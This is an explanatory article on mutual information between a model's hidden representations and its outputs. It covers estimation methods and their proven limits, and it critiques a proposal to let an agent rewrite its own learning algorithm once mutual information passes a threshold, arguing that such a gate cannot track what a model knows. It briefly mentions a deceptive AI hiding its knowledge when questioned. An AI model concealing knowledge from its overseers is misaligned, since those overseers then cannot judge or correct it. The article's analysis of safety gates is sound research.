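# Mutual information between a model's hidden representations and its outputs: what it measures, how well it can be estimated, and its use as a safety threshold

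## Entropy, mutual information and the three meanings of "output"

Mutual information comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. It measures, usually in bits, how much uncertainty about one variable falls when you learn the value of another. Neural network researchers compute it between a network's activations and another variable, such as the input text, the network's prediction or the correct answer. An ordinary test score covers only a model's outputs, but mutual information with the activations might show, as a single number, how much the model has worked out internally.

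A few authors propose using that number to decide what a system may do. Ando's *Emotion-Gradient Metacognitive RSI (Part I)* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that can rewrite its own learning algorithm, but only when the mutual information between its hidden state and the correct output exceeds a threshold, Γ, and a second, motivational signal is positive. The symbol comes from a companion paper, *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (Ando, 2025), where Γ is an "information-integration threshold" past which an agent that is fed its own outputs grows in complexity without bound. The proposal treats I(h; output), where h stands for the activations, as a measure of what the model knows. Whether it measures knowledge depends first on what mutual information is and on which "output" is used to calculate it.

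### From an input to a probability for each output

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer multiplies these vectors by matrices of learned weights, mixes in information from other positions in the text and applies simple non-linear functions. The vector at a given layer is the hidden representation, h, which has thousands of entries in a large model. For a fixed network, h is a function of the input x, so the same text gives the same vector.

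The last step turns h into probabilities. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, write it as

p = softmax(W h + b)

The matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so W h + b gives every token a score (b is a fixed offset). Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities p that are positive and sum to one. A program then picks either the most probable token or a random draw from p as the model's prediction, ŷ. The true answer, y, comes from a source outside the model, such as an answer key, a human label or the next word of a real document. It shaped the weights during training, but the formula for p doesn't include it.

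### Entropy and mutual information in bits

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a variable before anyone sees its value. For a variable A that takes the value a with probability p(a),

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. If A has k possible values, its entropy is at most log₂ k, which it reaches when all k are equally likely. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, derives the formula by counting messages. In a long message of N letters, each letter appears roughly in proportion to its probability, and there are roughly 2^(N·H(A)) such messages. Reading one of them therefore yields about N·H(A) bits.

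Witten then puts the message on a noisy telephone line. Alice sends A, and Bob hears B, sometimes wrongly. Once Bob has heard a particular b, his remaining uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities p(a|b). Averaging this over everything he might hear gives the conditional entropy, H(A|B), and what Bob has gained is the difference:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

Here H(A,B) is the entropy of the pair. The right-hand form is symmetrical, so activations carry as much information about an output as the output carries about the activations. The amount depends on which combinations of values occur. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) illustrates this with an object of random shape and colour, which share 2 bits, 1 bit or none depending on the pairings allowed.

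A hypothetical neural network classifies photographs as cats or dogs. Its hidden layer has only four possible states, each of which occurs for a quarter of the photographs.

| State of h | Probability of this state with y = cat | Probability of this state with y = dog | Prediction ŷ | Background z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | cat | indoors |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | cat | outdoors |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | dog | outdoors |
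| 4 | 0 | 1/4 | dog | indoors |

Half the photographs show cats, so H(y) is 1 bit. States 1 and 4 determine the animal, leaving 0 bits of uncertainty. In states 2 and 3 the two animals are equally likely, leaving 1 bit. The average, H(y|h), is 0.5 bits, so I(h;y) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. The other form, H(h) + H(y) − H(h,y), gives the same result. H(h) is 2 bits and the joint entropy of the six non-zero cells is 2.5 bits, so I(h;y) = 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5 bits.

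That half bit is an average over the whole table. A single activation vector has no mutual information with anything, because nothing about it is uncertain. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) defines mutual information as the average, over the joint distribution, of log [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))]. For state 1 with a cat, the ratio is 1/4 divided by 1/8, or 2, and its logarithm is 1 bit. For state 2 with a cat, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. One can calculate this "pointwise" value for a single pair, but only with the probabilities for the whole population.

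For the same network, mutual information changes with the population of inputs. If a classifier is shown only cats, H(y) falls to zero and so does I(h;y). *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats blocks of hidden states as random variables that depend on both the data distribution and the trained parameters, and uses mutual information only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning. Ando writes the threshold condition as I(hₜ;yₜ) > Γ at a time step t, when a running agent has just one activation vector. Anyone applying the rule would first have to choose a population of situations to average over, and the value of I(hₜ;yₜ) would depend on that choice.

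### What the quantity can and cannot do

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. I(h;y) cannot exceed H(y), because it equals H(y) minus H(y|h), which is never negative. A gate with Γ at or above H(y) would therefore never open. H(y) is itself at most log₂ of the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, this limits I(h;y) to 1 bit, however many entries h has. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the limit is 17 bits.

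The data processing inequality says that processing cannot add information. If A influences C only by way of B, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B). In a classifier the animal in front of the camera determines the photograph, the photograph determines h, and h determines ŷ, so

I(y;ŷ) ≤ I(y;h) ≤ I(y;x)

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) extends the chain through all the layers of a network, so that each layer holds at most as much information about the true label as the layer before it. In the toy classifier, the prediction loses information because it merges state 1, where the animal is certain, with state 2, where it is a guess. When the classifier predicts "cat", it is right three times in four, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so I(y;ŷ) is only 0.19 bits, compared with the 0.5 bits in h.

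The inequality holds only if nothing bypasses the middle variable. In a language model, the vector at one position in the text is only part of a layer, and later layers also draw on the other positions. Information about y at a single position can therefore rise with depth without violating the inequality. When Qian and colleagues use the inequality to relate prediction errors to activations, they apply it to the entire sequence of representations that the model produces while reasoning.

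Relabelling a variable one-to-one leaves mutual information unchanged, which follows from applying the data processing inequality to the relabelling and then to its reversal. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby consider this a merit, because two layers that carry the same information in quite different neurons get the same score. They also note a drawback. If y is a fixed function of x, randomly shuffling the inputs does not change the mutual information, so it cannot be used to distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one. Mutual information also does not measure whether labels are correct, so a classifier that labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat has the same I(y;ŷ) as a perfect one.

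### Prediction, true answer or chosen property

The habit of describing layers in these terms goes back to the information bottleneck. Shannon had left questions of meaning out of his theory. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed to bring relevance back in by naming a second variable: the relevant information in a signal X is whatever X reveals about some chosen Y. One looks for a compressed version of the signal, X̃, that minimises

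I(X̃;X) − β I(X̃;Y)

The first term is the number of bits X̃ keeps from the signal, the second is the number it keeps about Y, and β sets their relative weight. For a speech recording, Y might be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and each choice makes different parts of the sound relevant. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a later review, says that the use of mutual information here seems to rest more on an intuition about meaning and relevance than on a well-posed problem in information theory, although a link to one was found later. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the idea to neural networks in 2015, with layers in place of X̃, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby then tracked the two terms during training. They wrote Y for the desired output and Ŷ for the predicted one. Later papers have not always distinguished the two, and many use a third kind of variable.

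With the model's own prediction, the quantity is I(h;ŷ). If the program always picks the most probable token, the final h fixes ŷ completely, so H(ŷ|h) is zero and I(h;ŷ) equals H(ŷ), the variety of the model's answers. It then doesn't measure how firmly the internal state determines the output. The value is one bit for the toy classifier, and it would also be one bit for an untrained network with random weights that happened to answer "cat" half the time.

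*Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the mutual information between a context and a token sampled from the model's prediction equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The mutual information between the final activations and the token is the same, because the context determines the activations and the prediction depends only on them. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no", giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 in half of its contexts and 0.1 in the rest. The averaged prediction gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so its entropy is 1 bit. Each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits, regardless of which answers are correct.

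If "output" means the true answer, the quantity is I(h;y). It might show how much an ideal reader could learn about the correct answer from the activations, whether or not the model's own output step uses that information. Ando's condition uses this version, and Qian and colleagues set out to track it while models reason through mathematics problems. Their measurement differs from I(h;y) in two ways. First, they feed the text of the correct answer into the model and compare h with the resulting vector, which by the data processing inequality can carry no more information about h than the answer itself does. Second, because mutual information is hard to compute in high dimensions, they substitute another measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, whose values are not in bits.

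The third version, I(h;z), uses a property z chosen by the researcher, and might show that the network retains z. The toy classifier holds a full bit about whether the photograph was taken indoors, although the background alone reveals nothing about the prediction or the animal. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) splits the information in a model's representations into information about the current token and additional information about the token before it. Across 47 models, better performance went with less information about the current token and more of the additional information about the previous one. In *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, Wang, Ding and Zou (2025) take z to be the input sentence and define a model's "understanding" as the mutual information between the sentence and its representation, so no network could score higher than a plain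 copy of the sentence.

Ando's framework switches between two of these versions. The condition for self-modification uses I(h;y). A reward term in the same paper, Meaning Density, divides I(h;ŷ) by a measure of how complex h is, but the proof that Meaning Density stays finite bounds I(h;y) instead. An appendix then extends the definition to continuous outputs, supposedly word for word, but replaces ŷ with y. In the toy classifier, the two quantities differ by half a bit. With Γ at 0.75 bits, a gate that used I(h;ŷ) would open and a gate that used I(h;y) would stay shut, for the same network and the same photographs.

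## Why high mutual information is not the same as knowledge

A measure of knowledge should rise as a model learns and be higher for a model that gives right answers than for one that gives wrong ones. Mutual information does not reliably do either. Most neural networks are deterministic when in use (the input determines the activations), and this alone fixes many mutual information values before anyone measures them.

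### Every layer has the same information about the prediction

Let h be the whole state of one layer, that is, the activations at every position in the text. The prediction ŷ depends on the input x only by way of h, so the data processing inequality gives I(x;ŷ) ≤ I(h;ŷ). But h is a function of x, so it cannot carry more information about ŷ than x does, and I(h;ŷ) ≤ I(x;ŷ). Together,

I(h;ŷ) = I(x;ŷ)

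Mutual information with the output is the same at every layer, including the first, which has barely begun to process the text. It therefore can't be used to find where in a network an answer forms. With greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most probable token, the mutual information at every layer equals H(ŷ), the entropy of the answers, which measures how varied they are. A model that chose among four options by counting the letters in the question could score the full 2 bits.

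Layers can differ in how much information they have about the true answer, y, because a later layer can lose some of it. But if a network never makes a mistake, all its layers have the same amount. Its prediction equals y, so the last layer has the maximum, H(y), and by the data processing inequality every earlier layer has it too. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) makes this point and shows that the result holds approximately when y is nearly a function of x.

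### Training may leave I(h;y) unchanged

Suppose that a network gives a different h for every different input. Then h is just a relabelling of x, and relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged:

I(h;y) = I(x;y)

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) considers networks with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh, on a finite set of inputs. It concludes that for almost all weights, I(h;y) is a constant that does not depend on the network. If each question has one correct answer, this constant is H(y), the highest possible value, so a network with random weights reaches it before training.

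A hidden representation can have high mutual information with the model's output even if that information is very hard to extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) compares this to an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text. One solution is to count only "usable information", which a limited reader can extract.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost never produce the same h, even if h is only the final vector at the last position, which has the same size however long the text is. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because the paper constructs a setting of the weights that gives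 the two prompts different vectors. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of giving them the same vector. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent can't flatten a region of weights with volume into a set without any.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions, a finite number of training steps and step sizes between 0 and 1. It does not cover quantization, which rounds the numbers inside the network, and an engineer could still force a collision by giving two tokens the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations by trying tokens at each position until the resulting vector matches.

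Suppose a gate opens when I(h;y) > Γ, and h is a one-to-one function of the input x. If Γ is below I(x;y), the gate is open before training and stays open. Otherwise it never opens, however much the network learns. For a given Γ, the choice of questions determines whether the gate opens, and the model has no influence on it. Researchers who report that mutual information changes during training have often rounded the activations first, and they disagree about what the changes mean.

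### With continuous inputs, I(x;h) can be infinite

The mutual information between a model's input and its activations can be infinite. Suppose the input x is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the activation is h = 2x. Then h determines every binary digit of x, and each digit gives one bit of information. Since x has infinitely many binary digits, I(x;h) is infinite.

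In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove that the same happens at every layer of a deterministic network, for almost every choice of weights. The theorem requires that the input distribution have a continuous component and that the activation function never flatten out completely, as is true of tanh and the sigmoid. It does not cover ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and so can merge whole ranges of inputs. Where the theorem applies, Amjad and Geiger advise against estimating I(x;h) from data, since the estimate would reflect the estimator and the dataset more than the true value.

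Computers store numbers with finite precision, which is partly why *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) assumes a finite set of inputs, and text is made of discrete tokens anyway. The mutual information is then finite, but it is no more revealing. For a one-to-one network, I(x;h) equals H(x) whatever the weights. With 1,024 equally likely examples, that is 10 bits. Amjad and Geiger point out that with finitely many inputs, the value can change only when two inputs with different activations begin to share the same ones, or when two inputs with the same activations begin to differ. A small change to the weights will almost never cause either.

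Adding random noise to h also makes I(x;h) finite and lets it vary with the weights, but its value then depends on the amount of noise. In the example of h = 2x, reading h to one more binary digit raises the mutual information by one bit.

### Four questions, and a model that is always wrong

A model can be wrong every time and lose no mutual information, like the classifier that swaps every cat and dog. As an example, we use a test with four equally likely questions, each with a different correct answer, and three deterministic models that each have a distinct h for every question.

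| Question | True answer y | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | B | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | C | D | A |
| 4 | D | D | A | A |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| I(h;y) | | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| I(h;ŷ) | | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

H(y) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In all three models, h identifies the question and hence its correct answer, so H(y|h) is zero and I(h;y) is 2 bits. Models 1 and 2 each give four different answers equally often, so H(ŷ) is 2 bits. Because h fixes the answer each model gives, I(h;ŷ) is also 2 bits for both, although Model 1 is always right and Model 2 is always wrong. Model 3 answers "A" to every question, so its I(h;ŷ) is 0 bits, lower than Model 2's, even though it is right a quarter of the time.

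A model can match four questions with four different answers in 24 ways, and all 24 score 2 bits on both measures. Only one gets every question right and nine get every question wrong, so Model 2 isn't a rare exception.

Amjad and Geiger construct a related example in which the problem is how easily the class can be read from the output. Two networks sort inputs into two equally common classes, and both outputs contain the full bit of information about the class. In the first network, checking whether the output exceeds 0.5 is enough to identify the class. That check gives no information about the class in the second network, which requires a more complicated rule.

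Model 2's activations do contain the correct answers, and anyone who knew the permutation could recover them. Whether this means that Model 2 knows the answers depends on what knowledge requires, and researchers do not use the word consistently. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared work on language models with the standard philosophical definitions of knowledge and found inconsistencies and gaps.

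### Flint's counterexamples

*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) opens a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, that tries to define knowledge in purely physical terms. Flint wants to be able to tell what a trained system knows by looking inside it, because a deceptive system might hide its knowledge when questioned. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly built up detailed knowledge of the people in the house.

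Under one candidate definition, a region of space accumulates knowledge when its mutual information with its surroundings increases. Flint imagines a computer in a shipping container that uses a camera to find an object and stores the object's location in memory. Repeating this many times with the object in different places shows that the computer has gained mutual information with the container, whatever format the memory uses. But the light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's case, where it excites electrons and breaks chemical bonds. Those traces depend on where the object is, so the case also gains mutual information with the location, yet nobody would say that the case knows where the object is. The definition would also imply that a rock orbiting the Earth knows a great deal about human affairs.

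The other counterexample is about self-knowledge. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor is surely learning something. But I(A;A) = H(A) for any variable, so the computer's mutual information with itself is already at its maximum before the work begins. One reader objected that a part of the computer must be gaining information about the whole. The objection holds if the memory that stores the diagram is compared with the processor alone. If "the whole" includes the memory, the mutual information is the memory's entropy, which could be as high for random digits as for a correct diagram. With greedy decoding, I(h;ŷ) has much the same defect, because ŷ is a function of h.

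Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because mutual information doesn't measure whether the information is useful or accessible. The claim that information is necessary also needs some qualification, because a fact that never varies has zero entropy. If a model knows that 1 + 1 = 2, its mutual information with that fact is zero unless the researcher also includes sums with different answers.

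### Replies in defence of mutual information

Some readers thought Flint had given up too early. A commenter called duck_master wrote under Flint's post that mutual information is "basically the right definition" and accepted that the rock has knowledge. How much it has depends on the level of description. The rock holds traces of human affairs when described as a quantum object, but little more than its rough chemistry and largest cracks when described as an ordinary lump of stone. For a neural network, this would mean deciding which differences between activation vectors count before computing anything.

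Another reader suggested keeping mutual information as the basic definition and calling it accessible when it makes an object better at reaching some goal. Flint replied that this would require defining what a goal is.

The traces on the computer's case also seem fragile. Readers pointed out that they can be detected only by measuring the case extremely precisely, while a much rougher measurement can recover the location stored in memory. Uncertainty about everything else that has struck the case would blur the traces further. One reader compared this to a message encrypted with a random key, which reveals nothing to someone without the key.

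This last reply is a good one and also applies to networks. Adding a little noise to h makes two inputs with nearly identical vectors hard to tell apart, so I(h;y) can fall below I(x;y), and a trained network can score differently from an untrained one. But the reply doesn't resolve the problem of Model 2, whose wrong answers may be just as robust as Model 1's right ones. It also doesn't resolve the case of a computer that merely records everything it observes, because digital storage resists noise. Flint objects that such a computer would count as more knowledgeable than a person who can't recall the observations but can build models from them and act.

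Flint told duck_master that a vacuum cleaner that stores videos of people would be less concerning than one with a working understanding of human psychology, because only the second is ready to act on its information. duck_master proposed that information is ready for action if its representation is simple enough. Flint gave the counterexample of a piece of wood on which someone has carved the moon's position night after night. The carving is simple, but it isn't actionable in the way a textbook on Newtonian mechanics is.

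### Dretske: information that causes a belief

The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge on information theory, which he summarizes in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). On his account, a signal carries the information that something is the case only if its probability is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given what the receiver already knows alone. He defines knowledge as a belief caused by such information.

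Dretske requires certainty for several reasons. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red and the information that it is large without carrying the information that it is both, because the probability of both might be lower than 0.9. Information would also be lost along a chain of good but imperfect copies. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on the theory, considers the requirement a mistake, but not one fatal to the general plan. Dretske answers the objection that nothing is ever certain by saying that some conditions have to be held fixed. For example, a voltmeter carries information about voltage as long as one disregards the possibility that its spring has failed. With a neural network, someone would have to decide which unusual inputs to disregard.

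Mutual information averages how much information signals carry, but Dretske argues that what they carry can't be averaged, since there is no meaningful average of the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married. Under his theory, one would instead check which statements about y each state of h guarantees. An activation pattern that raised the probability of "cat" from 0.5 to 0.9 would add to I(h;y), but it would not carry the information that the animal is a cat, because it would not guarantee that this is true.

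Second, the information would have to cause the belief. If we treat a model's answer as its belief, Model 1 knows all four answers and Model 2 knows none, since its beliefs are false. Model 3 also knows none. Its answer to the first question is correct, but it would have answered "A" regardless, so the information in h did not cause the answer. Dretske's test is therefore stricter than accuracy, which is 25% for Model 3.

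Dretske also holds that recognising something means discarding information. To recognise the letter A, a system has to discard the size and colour of the particular letter, and a machine that simply passed on everything it received would recognise nothing. This is nearly the reverse of Wang, Ding and Zou's definition of understanding, which gives a plain copy the top score.

### Kolchinsky and Wolpert: information that matters to survival

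Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, keep the bits but count only some of them. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing. To find it, one scrambles the correlations between the two, lets time pass and compares the outcome with what would have happened otherwise:

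value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

V is a "viability function", for which Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of the system's state, because a living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of the arrangements its matter could take. Moving rocks between fields hardly affects how many crumble within a year, so a rock's information has almost no value. Birds that have hidden food in a forest are more likely to die if someone moves them to a random place, so their information has a high value. The value can also be negative, as it is for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

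The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information that a system can keep without its viability changing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a system that has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits about its surroundings that don't affect its viability. Its mutual information with its surroundings is 1,001 bits, of which only 1 is semantic.

A language model continues to exist whether or not it answers correctly, so a researcher applying the method to one would probably replace viability with a score such as accuracy. Scrambling the link between questions and activations brings both Model 1 and Model 2 to chance accuracy, 25%. The value of the information is therefore +75 percentage points for Model 1 and −25 for Model 2, even though their mutual information is the same. The models also differ in how many bits they need to keep their original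 scores. Model 1 needs both of its bits to stay at 100%, while Model 2 needs only one to stay at 0%. If Model 2's activations indicate only that the question is 1 or 3, it answers "B" or "D", and both are wrong.

The substitution is open to an objection from Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who criticise approaches that assign a goal from outside because the information then has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. They concede that the scientist also chooses the viability function, but argue that survival is a precondition of nearly any goal.

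A measure based on effects also misses information that has not yet affected anything. Flint considered defining knowledge by its influence on action, but rejected the idea because of the example of a ship that charts a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the chart. The crew had surely learned something, but scrambling the chart would not have changed the ship's fate. The measure would also miss anything a robot vacuum cleaner had inferred about its owners but not yet acted on.

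## How mutual information is estimated, and the proven limits

The mutual information values so far came from small tables of probabilities. Nobody has such a table for a real network, so researchers have to estimate mutual information from a sample of inputs and the corresponding activations and answers. The difficulty depends on which "output" they chose and on how large the true value is. Papers on estimation mostly use natural logarithms, so the values below are in nats unless marked as bits.

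### When the network supplies the probabilities

For a single output token, I(h;ŷ) is easy to compute. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The network outputs each prediction as a list of probabilities, so both terms can be estimated by running the model on N texts. When N is small, the estimate is too low on average, because the averaged prediction misses some tokens that other texts would have made likely. This error shrinks as N grows.

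The method fails for long outputs. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a reply of 100 tokens can take more than 10^511 forms, so no computer can store the averaged list. The probability of one reply in its own context is easy to compute by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but its average probability over all contexts is hard to estimate. That average depends on the rare other contexts that could have produced the same reply, and a sample may not include any of them.

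*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gives a lower and an upper bound for this situation. Both use K contexts with one reply sampled for each, and divide each reply's probability in its own context by its average probability across the sampled contexts. The lower bound includes the reply's own context in that average, and the upper bound leaves it out. Suppose the replies carry 100 nats of information about their contexts and K is 1,024. The lower bound then can't exceed 6.9 nats, while the upper bound is at least 100 nats on average and may be far higher, so together they barely narrow the range of possible values.

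The easy method also requires h to include everything that the prediction depends on. A vector from halfway through the text, or a few hundred neurons picked from a layer, determines only part of the computation. The probability of ŷ given that part is an average over all the texts that share it. The network doesn't provide this average or the probability of the true answer y given h, so in these cases researchers need an estimator that works from samples alone.

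### Bins and nearest neighbours

The most direct estimator divides the range of each variable into bins, counts the sample points in each combination of bins, and puts the frequencies into the formula for mutual information. *Estimating Mutual Information*, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, describes two errors in this method. Binning changes the variables' mutual information, and frequencies in a sample differ from true probabilities. Narrower bins reduce the first error but increase the second. The estimate converges to the right value only if the sample grows to infinity first and the bins shrink afterwards.

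With many dimensions, the second error dominates. Suppose h has 50 entries and each entry gets two bins, "low" and "high". This makes 2^50 cells, or about 10^15. If the entries vary fairly independently, almost every vector in a sample of 10,000 has a cell to itself, so the cell identifies the input and therefore its label. The estimated H(y|h) is zero, and with ten equally common labels the mutual information estimate is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, the highest possible value. Randomly assigned labels would give the same estimate.

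Kraskov and colleagues replaced the fixed bins with distances between data points, and researchers call the result KSG after their initials. It works as follows for a continuous h and y:

1. For each sample point, find its k-th nearest neighbour (k is a small number such as 3). The distance between two points is the larger of their distance in h and their distance in y.
2. Count the points that are closer than this in h alone, n_h, and in y alone, n_y.
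3. Average over all N points:

I(h;y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_h + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

The digamma function, ψ, is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If h and y are unrelated, many points are near each other in one variable but far apart in the other, so the two counts are large and the terms cancel to about zero. If they are closely related, points that are near each other in h are also near each other in y, so the counts fall and the estimate rises.

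The derivation assumes that the probability density is constant in the small box between each point and its k-th neighbour. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, proved that the estimate nevertheless converges to the true value as the sample grows. Convergence is very slow in high dimensions, where even the nearest neighbour is far away. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) gives the bias as roughly N^(−1/d) for N samples, where d is the number of dimensions of h and y together. Halving the bias therefore takes 2^d times as many samples, or about a million times as many for d = 20. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also puts the practical limit for KSG at about 20 dimensions, while one layer of a large language model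 has thousands.

KSG is also inaccurate for strong relationships, even between two single numbers. The counts n_h and n_y can't be lower than k − 1, so the formula can't return more than ψ(N) − ψ(k), which is 8.3 nats for 10,000 samples and k = 3. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) proves that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the true mutual information. When y is almost a function of h, the points lie along a thin line, and the density varies greatly inside a box around any of them. The paper's remedy is to fit a narrow, rotated box to each point's neighbours. This removes the maximum, but it assumes that the relationship is nearly straight at that scale.

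### A lower bound from any predictor

If someone can predict y from h, then h must contain information about y, and the quality of the predictions shows how much at the least. Let q(y|h) be the probability that some predictor gives to the true answer after reading h. The predictor could be a small probe trained for the purpose. Its average loss is the cross-entropy,

CE = average of −ln q(y|h) = H(y|h) + average of KL(p(y|h) ‖ q(y|h))

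KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so CE is never less than H(y|h). Substituting this into the definition of mutual information gives

I(h;y) = H(y) − H(y|h) ≥ H(y) − CE

Poole and colleagues credit this bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). In the toy classifier of cats and dogs, where I(h;y) is 0.5 bits, suppose a predictor gives the right animal a probability of 0.9 in states 1 and 4, and 0.5 in states 2 and 3. Its cross-entropy is 0.58 bits, so the bound is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 bits. If the predictor instead gives the right animal a probability of only 0.1 in states 1 and 4, its cross-entropy is 2.16 bits and the bound is −1.16 bits, which is true but useless. I(h;y) is still 0.5 bits, because only the predictor has changed.

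The network's own output layer is also a predictor that takes h as input, so for a single label or token, H(y) minus the model's ordinary test loss is a lower bound on I(h;y). A trained probe can improve on this bound only if it uses information in h that the output layer doesn't. Both bounds require measuring the loss on examples not used to train the predictor, because a predictor that had memorised its training examples would have a loss near zero on them whatever h contained.

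McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a margin of error for the cross-entropy. If the loss on a single example can't exceed F, then with probability 1 − δ the average over N examples is within

F √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

of its true value. Take a test with ten equally common answers and a predictor that always gives each answer at least 1%, so that F is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. With 10,000 examples, the margin at 99% confidence is 0.075 nats. If the measured loss is 0.5 nats, then I(h;y) is at least 2.30 − 0.50 − 0.075, or about 1.7 nats.

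This calculation requires knowing H(y), which is ln 10 here because the test has ten equally common answers by design. For free text, nobody knows H(y). One can still compare the losses of two predictors that read different layers, since H(y) is the same for both, but a difference might come from the predictors rather than the layers.

### Critics trained on shuffled pairs

Several neural estimators avoid H(y) by comparing true pairs with shuffled ones. A true pair is an h with its own y, and a shuffled pair is an h with the y of some other input. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two kinds of pair, so it is zero if shuffling makes no difference. A neural network called a critic learns to give each pair a score, f(h,y), that is high for true pairs and low for shuffled ones. Three formulas turn the scores into an estimate:

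| Estimator | Formula |
|---|---|
| MINE | mean of f over true pairs − ln(mean of e^f over shuffled pairs) |
| NWJ | mean of f over true pairs − mean of e^(f−1) over shuffled pairs |
| InfoNCE | mean over i of ln [ e^f(hᵢ,yᵢ) ÷ (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(hᵢ,yⱼ) ] |

MINE stands for Mutual Information Neural Estimator, NWJ is named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, and InfoNCE is also called contrastive predictive coding (CPC). If the means are exact, none of the formulas can exceed the true mutual information with any critic. Training adjusts the critic to raise the value. For MINE and NWJ, the value reaches the true mutual information when the scores equal the log of the ratio p(h,y) / (p(h) p(y)), up to a constant.

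In practice, the means are estimated from samples, which matters most for MINE. The logarithm of a sample mean is too low on average. MINE subtracts this logarithm, so its estimate can be too high. Poole and colleagues conclude that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds. NWJ does not take the logarithm of its second mean, so its estimate remains a lower bound on average.

InfoNCE tests how well a critic can match each hᵢ to its own yᵢ among the K candidates in a batch. The sum in the denominator includes the true pair's own term, so the denominator is at least e^f(hᵢ,yᵢ) / K. The fraction is therefore at most K, and the estimate is at most ln K. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) gives this proof, which holds for any critic. For a batch of 1,024 pairs, the limit is 6.9 nats, or 10 bits.

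With ten possible labels, I(h;y) never gets near this ceiling. For richer outputs, the ceiling may determine the estimate. A self-modification gate with Γ set at 8 nats could never open if its operators used InfoNCE with batches of 1,024, even if the true value were 100 nats. It is also a mistake to treat a low estimate as evidence of little information. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that a lower bound can't establish this. Larger batches raise the ceiling only slowly. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, note that a batch of K pairs takes K² evaluations of the critic. A ceiling of 20 nats would need a batch of 485 million pairs and more than 10^17 evaluations.

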